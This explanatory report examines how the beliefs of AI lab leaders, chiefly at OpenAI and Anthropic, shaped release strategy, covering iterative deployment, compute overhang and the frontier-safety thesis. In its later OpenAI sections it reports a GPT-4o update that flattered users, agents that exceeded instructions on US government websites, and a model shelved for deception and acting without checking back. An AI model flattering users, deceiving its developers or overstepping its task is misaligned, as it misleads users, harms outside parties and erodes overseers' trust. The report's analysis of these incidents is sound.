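# How the beliefs of AI lab leaders shaped the strategies of OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI and their rivals

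## The labs, their founders, and how to tell a cause from a justification

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot all train large AI models. They use broadly similar methods and compete for many of the same researchers and customers, but some let anyone download their models, while others keep the models on their own servers and sell access. A few have held finished models back. Their leaders also disagree publicly about what AI will become and who should control it.

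According to one common account of the industry, the labs act differently because their leaders believe different things. The blogger micheljusten, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, writes that clashing worldviews shape how billions of dollars flow and which policies governments write. A more cynical account is that leaders adopt whatever beliefs suit the business they already have. Both accounts fit much of what the labs have done, so telling them apart takes some care.

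### Terms

A frontier lab is a company that trains models at or near the highest current level of capability. That level keeps rising, so a lab can stop being a frontier lab if its models don't improve.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks, but the labs define it differently. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, while Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, says it must have all the cognitive abilities of the human brain. Hassabis's standard is harder to meet, so two leaders can give different dates for AGI even if they expect AI to develop in much the same way. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly every field.

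Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. People who expect a fast takeoff usually have recursive self-improvement in mind, where AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does the research faster. Expectations about takeoff speed matter a lot for strategy, because a three-month lead over rivals could be decisive to someone who expects takeoff to last a few weeks, but is an ordinary commercial advantage to someone who expects it to last decades.

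A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts. When a lab releases open weights, anyone can download, run and alter the model, though the training data and code may stay private. The lab cannot take the release back. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* points out that dangerous abilities in such a model may be impossible for any company to monitor, restrict or recall.

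A worldview is a leader's connected beliefs about how soon powerful AI will come, how dangerous it is, who should hold it and what it is for. The connections matter because one belief changes what follows from another. A leader who fears a fast, dangerous takeoff has a reason to want few labs and tight control, while one who fears monopoly has a reason to want many labs and freely available models.

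### A chain of departures

| Year | Lab | Founders | Where they came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | DeepMind (Google bought it in 2014) | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg, Mustafa Suleyman | Video games and neuroscience; machine-learning research; social enterprise |
| 2015 | OpenAI | Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others | Start-up investing; Tesla and SpaceX; the payments firm Stripe; Google |
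| 2021 | Anthropic | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and five colleagues | OpenAI |
| 2023 | Mistral | Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample, Timothée Lacroix | Google DeepMind (Mensch); Meta (the other two) |
| 2023 | xAI | Elon Musk, with a team of researchers | OpenAI, whose board Musk left in 2018 |
| 2023 | DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng | The Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer |
| 2025 | Meta Superintelligence Labs | Mark Zuckerberg, who put Alexandr Wang in charge | Meta; Wang came from the data-labelling firm Scale AI |

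Several of these labs exist because their founders left an earlier one or did not trust the people running it. Altman and Musk started OpenAI partly to keep Hassabis from controlling AGI alone, by micheljusten's account, and seven senior OpenAI employees then left to start Anthropic, reportedly over safety. Musk, by then at odds with OpenAI, founded xAI. Others have since broken away to start companies. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* lists Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI in 2024 to start Safe Superintelligence; Mira Murati, briefly OpenAI's chief executive, who founded Thinking Machines Lab; and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who clashed with its leadership over research direction and decided to start his own company.

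DeepSeek does not fit the pattern, since Liang came from finance rather than another AI lab. Meta created its new lab by reorganising within the company.

The early founders had much in common despite their quarrels. Legg belonged to the Extropians, a 1990s mailing list that helped popularise the idea of AGI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became the best-known person warning that AI could kill everyone, was also a member. In 2010 Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis and Legg to the investor Peter Thiel, who gave DeepMind its first major funding within weeks. Brockman reportedly ran a reading group at Stripe on LessWrong, the web forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's writing. All of this comes from micheljusten, who discloses working for a journalism organisation that receives funding from one of the main donors in AI safety. These people took AGI seriously when few others did, and they disagreed largely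 about whom to trust with it.

None of this establishes motive. Someone who leaves a leading lab to start a competitor usually has both a complaint and an ambition, and the departure looks the same whichever mattered more.

### Where the labs stand in December 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest public models. On 27 October, the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the current version of its Intelligence Index, which gives equal weight to office work, coding, science and general knowledge. By mid-November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second, according to *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A day later, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) placed Google's newest model third, with 61 points.

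The ranking of the top models depends on the test. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank Astra first on their own benchmark of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology.

Meta is further back. Its Muse Wonder scored 44, as Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) records, although Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) had introduced it a month earlier as a frontier model that leads on agents, meaning AI that carries out tasks by itself. (The related Muse Wonder Full did lead one of the index's nine component tests in October.)

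xAI is harder to place. It has merged with Musk's rocket company SpaceX, as the Chinese business site TMTPost reports in *四位掌权者，四种命运*, and now releases models under the name SpaceXAI. Its Grok 4.6 also scored 61, but in August and on an older version of the index, where Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) had it level with OpenAI and behind only Anthropic. That 61 and Gemini's are not comparable.

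Rankings in October showed how much the index version matters. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported on October 24 that a new model from the Chinese start-up Moonshot had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The index changed three days later, and the same two models then scored 46 and 57, respectively. The gap between the best open-weight model and the overall leader grew from 3 points to 12, mostly because of the choice of questions.

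Time is a steadier measure of the gap between open-weight and closed models than points. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) scored each open-weight model on a scale built for comparisons over time, then found when a public closed model had first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The lag grows daily until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi's was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November.

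Meta's Llama 3.1 405B trailed by 71 days at launch, DeepSeek-R1 by 130 and Kimi K3 by 95, so the lag has shown no steady trend. In a Mozilla report, which Tom's Hardware covered in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, the lag for the Chinese models was slightly longer. The best of them trail by roughly three or four months.

Those comparisons cover only public models, and the leading labs have better ones they have not released. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources to report that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than anything they sell. An Anthropic mathematician used one of them to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Even these models do not yet surpass people in virtually every field, so nobody has built superintelligence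 in the sense given above. But staff at both companies are now debating whether to release future frontier models at all.

### Why a founder's essay proves little

The leaders have explained themselves at length. In July 2026 alone, Axios counted essays or proposals from Hassabis, Dario Amodei, Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia. Huang argued for open models, which give more companies a reason to buy chips. Amodei, whose company sells closed models, wanted mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on chips and distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one), both of which help Chinese labs build open rivals. Zuckerberg, whose company depends on reaching billions of people, argued for giving everyone "personal superintelligence".

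Each of these proposals would plausibly help its author's business, but that does not make any of them insincere. Someone who thinks access to powerful AI should be restricted will tend to found a company that sells restricted access, and from then on their beliefs and income favor the same strategy. An outsider would struggle to tell this leader from one who chose the strategy for the money, because both would publish much the same essay.

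Training a frontier model already cost hundreds of millions of dollars in late 2025, according to Axios, and founders without a large company's cash flow have to raise that money from investors. Their essays also reach regulators and the researchers they hope to hire. Founders have reason to persuade all these readers, whether or not they believe everything they write.

An action is useful evidence of a founder's motives if belief-driven and money-driven founders would take it at very different rates. In a hypothetical example, a reader starts out thinking it equally likely that belief or money drove a lab's strategy. If 90% of belief-driven founders and 80% of money-driven founders would publish an essay about their principles, reading one should raise the reader's confidence that belief drove the strategy from 50% to only about 53%. If the founder instead does something that 30% of belief-driven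 founders would do but only 3% of money-driven founders would, that confidence should rise from 50% to about 91%.

A legal charter binds its authors in a way that an essay does not, but they can try to rewrite it. In December 2024 OpenAI's leadership proposed to release the business from its non-profit's control, saying that the company needed the investment, but gave up that part of the plan in May 2025 under outside pressure. A July 2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, described OpenAI's business as still controlled by the non-profit. It described Anthropic as a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose) with an independent trust that would in time select most of the board. It listed DeepSeek, Meta and Google's DeepMind as having ordinary for-profit structures.

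### Four checks

Four questions do better than reading essays. None is decisive alone, and they can give conflicting answers about the same lab.

One test is whether the leader stated the belief before having anything to gain from it. If a founder argued in a student thesis that governments should own all powerful AI, and ten years later started a lab that sells only to governments, the belief cannot have been an excuse for the sales. This test is vulnerable to selective quotation, because leaders talk so much that a patient searcher can find an early remark to match almost any later policy. The belief should therefore be one the leader repeated, and specific enough to rule out some policies.

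One test of whether a belief caused a decision is whether acting on it required a sacrifice. A lab that shuts a profitable exam-marking product because its founder thinks machines should not grade children gives up profit for that belief. But some sacrifices bring later benefits. A reputation for caution can win over nervous corporate customers, and a free model can draw in developers who go on to buy other services. The test should therefore count the loss the leader could reasonably expect at the time, minus the likely benefits.

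It also helps to compare rivals in the same position. If every lab in a country moves its headquarters to the same low-tax city, one founder's essay praising the city's intellectual life does not explain the move. If similar rivals choose differently, their leaders' beliefs may have mattered, but so may luck and internal politics. This is the hardest of the four tests to apply because no two labs are in quite the same position. DeepMind has Google's profits to draw on, while OpenAI and Anthropic grew on investors' money. Comparisons work best for one narrow decision over a short period.

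The remaining check is whether the strategy changed when the belief changed or when the market did. If a founder who has always said that AI tutors must be free starts charging for them the month after a big investor pulls out, and still says they must be free, then the market changed the strategy and the belief stayed the same. Real cases are usually less clear, because a leader under commercial pressure may sincerely change their mind and may announce the new view and the new policy on the same day. In such cases, it helps to look for any record of the leader's doubts from before the pressure began.

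## OpenAI and gradual public release

OpenAI's best-known strategy is iterative deployment, which means releasing successive models to the public early so that the company and society can learn from their use. Its staff developed this strategy after the company was founded, between 2019 and 2023, while deciding what to do with particular models. In *Ten years* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it one of the company's best decisions ever. By late 2026 OpenAI was also holding back a model it had planned to sell.

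### What Altman believed in 2015

In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, Altman wrote in a blog post that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In a second post soon afterwards, he asked governments to regulate it. He argued that regulation would ideally slow down the bad actors and speed up the good ones, because so much would depend on the first such system. Altman was then running Y Combinator, which invests in early-stage start-ups, and had no AI lab to promote.

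That May, Altman emailed Elon Musk that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested that Y Combinator start a project in which a non-profit would hold the technology on the world's behalf and the staff would earn startup-style pay if it worked. The email later became public through Musk's legal fight with OpenAI.

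So before he had much to gain from either belief, Altman thought that AI could be catastrophic and that Google should not develop it first. The email is weaker evidence than the posts, because by then he was proposing his own project. Someone who simply wanted to build AI would also say "It will happen anyway."

At Google's DeepMind, Hassabis hoped to manage the dangers of AI by gathering the best researchers in one team. According to *Book review: The Infinity Machine*, which discusses Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board and then used the plans they heard there to help start OpenAI. The fear that one company would control AI thus led to the founding of a competitor and the start of a race.

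OpenAI's habit of releasing models early more likely came from start-ups than from the 2015 posts or the email, which contain nothing to suggest it. If anything, someone who thinks the first superhuman system will determine everything that follows has a reason to keep quiet about it until it is safe. Y Combinator, by contrast, told founders to launch quickly, watch what users did and fix what was wrong. Altman went on giving similar advice. Sequoia Capital's *LIVE*, a summary of one of his later talks, recommends small teams that "ship continuously".

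### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of text for several paragraphs, but released only a much smaller version. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, it withheld the full model because of concerns that people would use large language models "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". Larger versions followed in May and August. OpenAI published the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

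Between GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI set up a profit-making arm and took a billion dollars from Microsoft. When GPT-3 was ready in 2020, the company did not publish the weights. It sold access through an interface, first to a limited group of developers and later to almost anyone. OpenAI gave several reasons: sales would help pay for research, few outsiders could afford to run so large a model, and a company that keeps a model on its own servers can cut off people who misuse it. The last reason is a real safety argument, but keeping the model on its own servers also let OpenAI charge for access, so its behaviour in 2020 is consistent with either motive.

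OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". Mallaby reports that it did so rather hastily, after hearing a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch a similar product it had already built. He concludes that once consumers took to ChatGPT, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled" across the industry.

If Mallaby is right, fear of a competitor set the date of the most important release in OpenAI's history. This is evidence that market pressure mattered more than belief, but only limited evidence. OpenAI had already been widening access to its models for two years, and a rumour about a rival can only hurry a company that is already willing to release. Anthropic had a comparable chatbot at the time and had chosen not to launch it.

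### The argument of February 2023

Altman set out the full case three months later in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). ChatGPT was already a hit by then, which gave OpenAI strong commercial reasons to defend quick releases and makes the essay weaker evidence of motive. But the essay is specific enough to check against what the company did next.

OpenAI's case for gradual public release starts from the claim that a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one. If capabilities arrive in steps, people and governments have time to understand them, adapt the economy and write regulations, and can work out what they want while mistakes still do fairly little harm.

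The blogger Scott Alexander (2023), in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, accepted much of the case for gradual release but argued that it didn't support the pace of OpenAI's releases. A company following it would release one model, then wait until society had adapted and safety researchers had learned what they could before releasing another. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in late November 2022, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February and was about to announce GPT-4, although in his view nobody thought society had adapted to any of them.

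Alexander also thought that harmless chatbots had a hidden cost, because they draw money and talent into the field and so bring dangerous systems closer. He pointed to the forecasting site Metaculus, where the expected date of superintelligence had moved from about 2043 to 2031. That would leave safety researchers eight years instead of twenty. (He suspected the forecasters of overreacting.)

Altman also wrote in the essay that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, which made planning "in a vacuum" very difficult. He argued that developers should learn by deploying weaker systems first, which would reduce the number of situations in which humanity has only one chance to get things right.

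Nate Soares had objected to the claim about gradual transitions when Altman showed him a draft. Soares then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that had worked on AI risk since long before OpenAI existed. He expected AI to change sharply at some point whether or not companies had released earlier systems, so lessons from systems too weak to be dangerous might fail just when they were needed. He also suspected that the argument was a rationalisation for work that AI researchers enjoy. There were other ways to learn from existing models, such as studying their internal workings, which he estimated could keep researchers busy for years without anyone building a stronger model. Altman published the claim unchanged.

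The case for gradual release depends on which side of this disagreement is right. If the last safe system closely resembles the first dangerous one, experience with the safe one is about the best preparation available. If it doesn't, a long record of successful releases is little evidence that the next system will be safe, and it may do harm by making everyone confident.

Altman's third claim was that wide access leads to more research, more people contributing ideas and "decentralized power". Soares agreed that the benefits of AGI should be shared, but not, at first, access to it. He thought an early AGI might be able to overpower the rest of the world, so giving one to everyone would be like putting a nuclear bomb in every household. Altman's claim fits a world where people's AIs are roughly equal in power and defending is about as easy as attacking.

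Altman wrote that OpenAI would "significantly change" its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and harms shifted. Alexander compared the essay to an imaginary ExxonMobil statement that makes admirable promises to do what environmentalists ask once climate change becomes a real threat, but includes no plan to pump less oil until then. The comparison is apt because Altman named no event that would trigger the change.

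OpenAI had been more definite in its 2018 charter. It promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious rival that came close to building AGI first, and to help that rival instead. It suggested "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. But as Alexander noted, somebody still has to decide which rivals count as safety-conscious and when the odds have passed one half.

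### Fewer idle chips, slower takeoff

AGI could arrive soon or late, and the takeoff after it could be slow or fast. Altman wrote in a footnote that many people at OpenAI considered short timelines with a slow takeoff the safest of the four combinations. This was the most unusual step in the argument, because people worried about AGI might at first be expected to want it later.

The reason is compute overhang, meaning computing power that already exists but that nobody yet knows how to use well. Suppose a program as good as a human researcher needs 1,000 chips to run. If someone writes it when the largest data centre has 10,000 chips, they can run ten copies there and need to build more capacity to run more. If someone writes it many years later, when the largest data centre has 10 million chips, they can run 10,000 copies on the first day. The later discovery gives the world more time before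 the program exists, but much less time to adjust once it does.

Alexander, who stressed that he was guessing at OpenAI's reasoning, described a related argument about research. If people find the efficient methods now, progress will then depend mainly on hardware, which is expensive, slow to build and hard to hide. If they don't, a moderately superhuman AI might find those methods itself and improve enormously without more chips.

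This did not convince him, and neither did the related argument that a careful lab should build a lead now and use it to work on safety later. OpenAI's leads had lasted only months before rivals caught up. One safety researcher told him that the case for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on, but no longer did.

A more awkward problem is that the footnote's argument holds only if chips remain scarce. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres over four years. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) defended "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" by arguing that cheap, plentiful AI will make everyone prosperous, but he did not mention the overhang.

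The owner of a busy data centre can still make a sudden jump in capability, because chips that serve chatbot users could be switched to running thousands of copies of a better program. This weakens the reply OpenAI could make, that its chips create no overhang because they aren't idle. The 2023 essay even suggested that leading labs might one day agree to limit the growth of computing power used for new models. OpenAI's strategy on computing power followed the demand for AI, and the safety argument no longer featured in it.

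### OpenAI's reply, and the dispute over GPT-2

OpenAI answered its critics more fully in 2025 in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company wrote that it used to picture AGI as a single moment when toy systems gave way to world-changing ones. On that view, the only way to practise for AGI was to treat existing models with "outsized caution", as OpenAI said it had done with GPT-2. It now saw AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. On this newer view, the way to make the next system safe was to learn from the current one, so that deployment "aids rather than opposes safety".

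This correctly identifies the disagreement with Soares but does little to settle it, because steady progress up to 2025 did not rule out a sharp jump later. OpenAI had partly conceded this point in 2023, when Altman wrote that even a transition that began slowly would probably go fast in its final stages.

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, disputed this history, The Decoder reports. He argued that the staged release of GPT-2 was already iterative deployment, and that many safety experts had appreciated the caution given what people knew at the time. The sequence of events supports him. OpenAI released a small model, watched how people used it and then released a larger one, which is very close to what Alexander later asked for.

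GPT-2's harmlessness counts against caution in general if OpenAI overreacted, but if its caution was a sensible first step, it shows only that this precaution turned out to be unnecessary, as most do. Altman's account has since moved somewhat closer to Brundage's. In April 2026 he still called the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced", but he also wrote that it had led OpenAI to discover iterative deployment.

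### The flattering update of April 2025

A few weeks after that 2025 statement, OpenAI faced a small, clear test of its claim that real use reveals what other methods miss. On 25 April it finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, who posted examples of it praising absurd business ideas and applauding a decision to stop taking medication.

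OpenAI later explained how this had happened. The update had done well on standard tests, and people seemed to like it in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but none of the checks before launch measured flattery. OpenAI's leaders relied on the test and trial results and launched the update. By Sunday 27 April, complaints had made the problem obvious. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

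This quick response fits the doctrine of gradual release well. Within a weekend, users found problems that the tests had missed, and OpenAI could withdraw the model because it ran on the company's servers.

The cause of the fault fits the case for gradual release less well. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and concluded that this had probably weakened the signals that kept flattery in check. Because people like being agreed with, the feedback that was supposed to help OpenAI learn about its model had also trained the model to please them, and the trial users had approved of the result. Public complaints exposed the problem, but subtler flattery might have kept getting good ratings for months.

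The experts' unease also suggests that OpenAI could have found the problem without a release. OpenAI evidently agreed, since it promised to block future launches over such concerns even when the measurements looked good.

### What changed in Altman's stated beliefs

In *Our principles*, published on 26 April 2026, Altman described iterative deployment as one of the most important things OpenAI had figured out. In 2023 he had presented it mainly as a way for developers and society to learn, but he now discussed it under the heading of "resilience" and emphasised what everyone else must do. If a model could help someone create a new pathogen, society would need defences that work against any pathogen. If models became good at hacking, people would need to use them quickly to repair vulnerable software. Altman added that this was not OpenAI's only safety strategy, and that the company still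 had to make its systems safe.

He also admitted that the aims could conflict. OpenAI, he wrote, might sometimes have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience", giving users less in order to protect society. He expected that labs and governments would sometimes have to solve serious safety problems together before going further. The principles contain no equivalent of the charter's promise to stop competing with a rival.

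Critics thought the document loosened OpenAI's earlier commitments. Euronews (2026) contrasted the charter's statement that OpenAI's primary duty is to humanity with the newer text, which asks society to contend with each new level of AI. In TechRadar's *‘We will learn quickly and course-correct’*, Graham Barlow found the safety language hard to reconcile with a plan that in practice meant shipping faster to more people. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* pointed out that Altman offered a choice between a few companies controlling superintelligence and ordinary people having access to it, and left out the possibility of many competing providers. If people's access depends on one company's servers, that company can still cut them off.

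The commercial setting had changed too. In June 2026, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published *Built for broad benefit*, a plan for the company's next phase. According to TechRadar's *'Entirely automating everything is not the future we want'*, the plan's goals were to build an automated AI researcher, speed up the economy and give everyone on Earth a personal AGI. OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock-market listing on the day the plan was published.

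A personal AGI for everyone requires public release, but an automated researcher works just as well, or better, if OpenAI keeps it for internal use.

### Models held back in 2026

Weeks later, in June, OpenAI at first gave its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners, at the request of the Trump administration. Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026).

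Security failures then led OpenAI to halt some of its internal work. In July it disclosed a cyberattack involving its models on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had stopped reinforcement learning, a kind of training, for two weeks on the models it next meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company had also expanded the automated monitoring of its models, which took computing power equal to roughly 20% of that being monitored.

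OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on dangerous capabilities, sets two thresholds. When a model reaches the lower one, High, the company must reduce the risks sufficiently before deploying it. Critical, the upper threshold, requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to deploy the model. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that a model called Astra was the first to reach Critical for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

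OpenAI released it anyway, with stronger safeguards, as GPT-6 Astra. Later that month it added two cheaper models, which *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* presented as bringing Astra's advances to everyday work. So far this was still iterative deployment, at a pace similar to the one Alexander had described.

On Friday 25 September OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. Hours later it paused training of its latest models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that agents had found developer keys for Department of Education data but collected only public information. Other agents took freely available material from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online without being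 told to. The evaluator Transluce said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack an Education Department website, which OpenAI has not confirmed. OpenAI said it would resume training only when confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again.

The following Monday, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it had shown high levels of deception and would go beyond its assigned task without checking back. The problem was closely tied to the main improvement planned over GPT-6 Astra, which, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, was the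 ability to work without human help.

Users caught what OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o had missed. OpenAI found the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra in internal testing, and users never saw the model. That is a better outcome, and it weakens the claim that a developer has to release a system to learn how it behaves.

The incidents on government websites are harder to reconcile with iterative deployment, which assumes that a model first comes into contact with the world at release, so a company can control that contact by choosing what to release and to whom. An agent with internet access can affect outsiders while its developers are still training or testing it. OpenAI did learn from these incidents, but the agencies involved had not consented to them.

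It is unclear whether belief drove the caution. The pauses lost OpenAI time in a close race, and giving up a planned flagship release means losing sales, so these decisions are stronger evidence of belief than an essay is. But OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares, had a notorious security failure behind it, and faced lawmakers pressing it to slow down, all of which gave it strong business reasons not to release a deceptive agent. Altman's old warning that the balance of benefits and harms might shift is some evidence that belief mattered, since he published it three years before OpenAI acted on it. The 2025 statement was more precise, raising the possibility of limiting a risky model to trusted users or releasing things the AI had made instead of the AI itself.

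A lab that withholds its best model loses some sales, but it can use the model to speed up its own work. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, wrote in September that Astra was "probably our biggest competitive advantage" before its general release, because it had moved some of his team's plans forward by six months. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes him and adds OpenAI's figure that by mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 days of AI agents' work for every human working day. GPT-6.1 Astra may be a different case, because Jain said that OpenAI wanted its development to be safe inside the company as well.

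The podcaster Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the gap between internal and public models to widen because, as progress speeds up, the same delay creates a larger difference in ability. Release also requires work that doesn't advance research, such as building safeguards and satisfying lawyers, while the reward for reaching superintelligence first keeps growing. Patel finds it inconsistent to call a model too untrustworthy for the public and then let it build its successor, where a hidden fault could do far more damage. He proposes barring labs from using a model to develop the next one until the earlier model has been public for at least 90 days.

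Patel's rule is close to Altman's 2023 argument, and OpenAI's 2026 schedule would have been hard to reconcile with it. GPT-6.1 Astra was due about a month after GPT-6 Astra came out. If the older model helped build the newer one, the rule would have forbidden it. Iterative deployment still describes how OpenAI treats the models it sells, and by mid-November the company had released another, GPT-6.2 Astra. But the term doesn't fit a lab that uses its strongest models in private, because the public can't adapt to a system it has never used.

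## Anthropic and safety research at the frontier

Anthropic's founders think AI could cause a catastrophe, yet they build some of the most capable AI in the world. Their reason, the frontier-safety thesis, is that safety research needs the most capable models, so safety-minded people should build them. On this view, Anthropic makes everyone safer by competing, but if it is wrong, the founders have added a strong competitor to a race they consider dangerous.

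### The break with OpenAI

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and five colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), citing several former employees, reports that the group left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and did not trust those leaders with such a powerful technology. Some of these employees also mentioned personal conflicts between Altman and Dario Amodei.

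In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) dates his work on AI's risks to 2016, when he co-wrote an early paper on how learning systems can go wrong by accident. That was five years before Anthropic was founded, so he did not invent the concern to sell Claude.

The founders had also done a lot to speed up AI. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), in 2019 several of them worked out scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more computing power and data, and the same team led the training of GPT-3. This work did much to show the field why it should build large models, and the founders later objected to how OpenAI handled them.

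### The frontier-safety thesis

In March 2023, Anthropic argued that AI might match people at most intellectual work within a decade. It reasoned that the computing power behind the largest models had grown about tenfold a year, and that more computing power had reliably produced more capable models. Anthropic conceded that almost everyone who makes such claims about their own work turns out to be wrong, but thought the evidence was strong enough to justify preparing for the possibility.

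Meanwhile, nobody knew how to train a very powerful system to behave well reliably. People checking the work of a system more capable than themselves would be like a chess novice, who can't spot a grandmaster's bad moves. Fast progress might also lead companies and countries to race, and tempt them to deploy systems they had no good reason to trust.

Anthropic argues that safety research requires building large models, because the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods also need a capable model. In Constitutional AI, for example, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, which a weak model does badly. Researchers must also test whether each method still works as models grow. Finally, Anthropic expected that if large models turned out to be very dangerous, only work on large models would produce convincing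 evidence of the danger.

Anthropic admitted that safety research at the frontier could speed up the development of the systems it worries about. It weighed this against the danger that the most careful researchers would only ever study models "far behind the frontier".

This argument supports studying models near the frontier, but not necessarily leading it. By late 2026 anyone could download models only three or four months behind the best public ones, and do much of the research that Anthropic had in mind in 2023. The argument is stronger for unreleased models. But outsiders can examine those without building them if a lab gives them access, as Anthropic did in autumn 2026 when it began working with embedded evaluators, outside testers who have access similar to an employee's. A lab that cared less about safety might not grant that access.

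### What Anthropic promised in three scenarios

Anthropic did not claim to know how hard the safety problem is, and planned for three possibilities.

In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques are largely good enough, and safety failures are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's choices would then matter much less. Its work would bring useful applications sooner, and it might turn to helping governments with problems such as shifts in power between countries.

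In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is plausible but a large scientific effort can prevent it. Anthropic promised to identify the dangers, find safe ways to train powerful systems and spread those methods to others. It expected safety research to make the most difference in this scenario.

In the pessimistic scenario, people cannot control a system much more capable than themselves, so nobody should build one. Anthropic promised that in that case it would collect evidence that safety techniques don't work and "sound the alarm", so that the world's institutions could stop the development of dangerous AI. If the problem was almost that hard, everyone might instead work on safety research and halt AI progress in the meantime.

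Anthropic could lose its business by keeping its promise for the pessimistic scenario, and would find it hard to know when to act on it. The company warned that a pessimistic scenario might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist. It concluded that it should assume it might be in the pessimistic scenario until it had sufficient evidence otherwise, but did not say what evidence would be sufficient. In November 2026 Amodei still wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

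### Benefits and authoritarian states

Amodei gave other reasons for continuing in his later essays. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he suggested that powerful AI might compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five or ten. He had trained as a biologist and moved into AI hoping to speed up medical research. If he is right, delaying AI would also harm people, because treatments would reach them later or not at all.

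He also argued there that a coalition of democracies should secure a lead in AI and restrict their adversaries' access to advanced chips. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he counted AI-enabled tyranny among the main dangers and worried most about the Chinese Communist Party. But he thought democracies could also use AI against their own citizens. He wrote that they should use it for defence, except in ways that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

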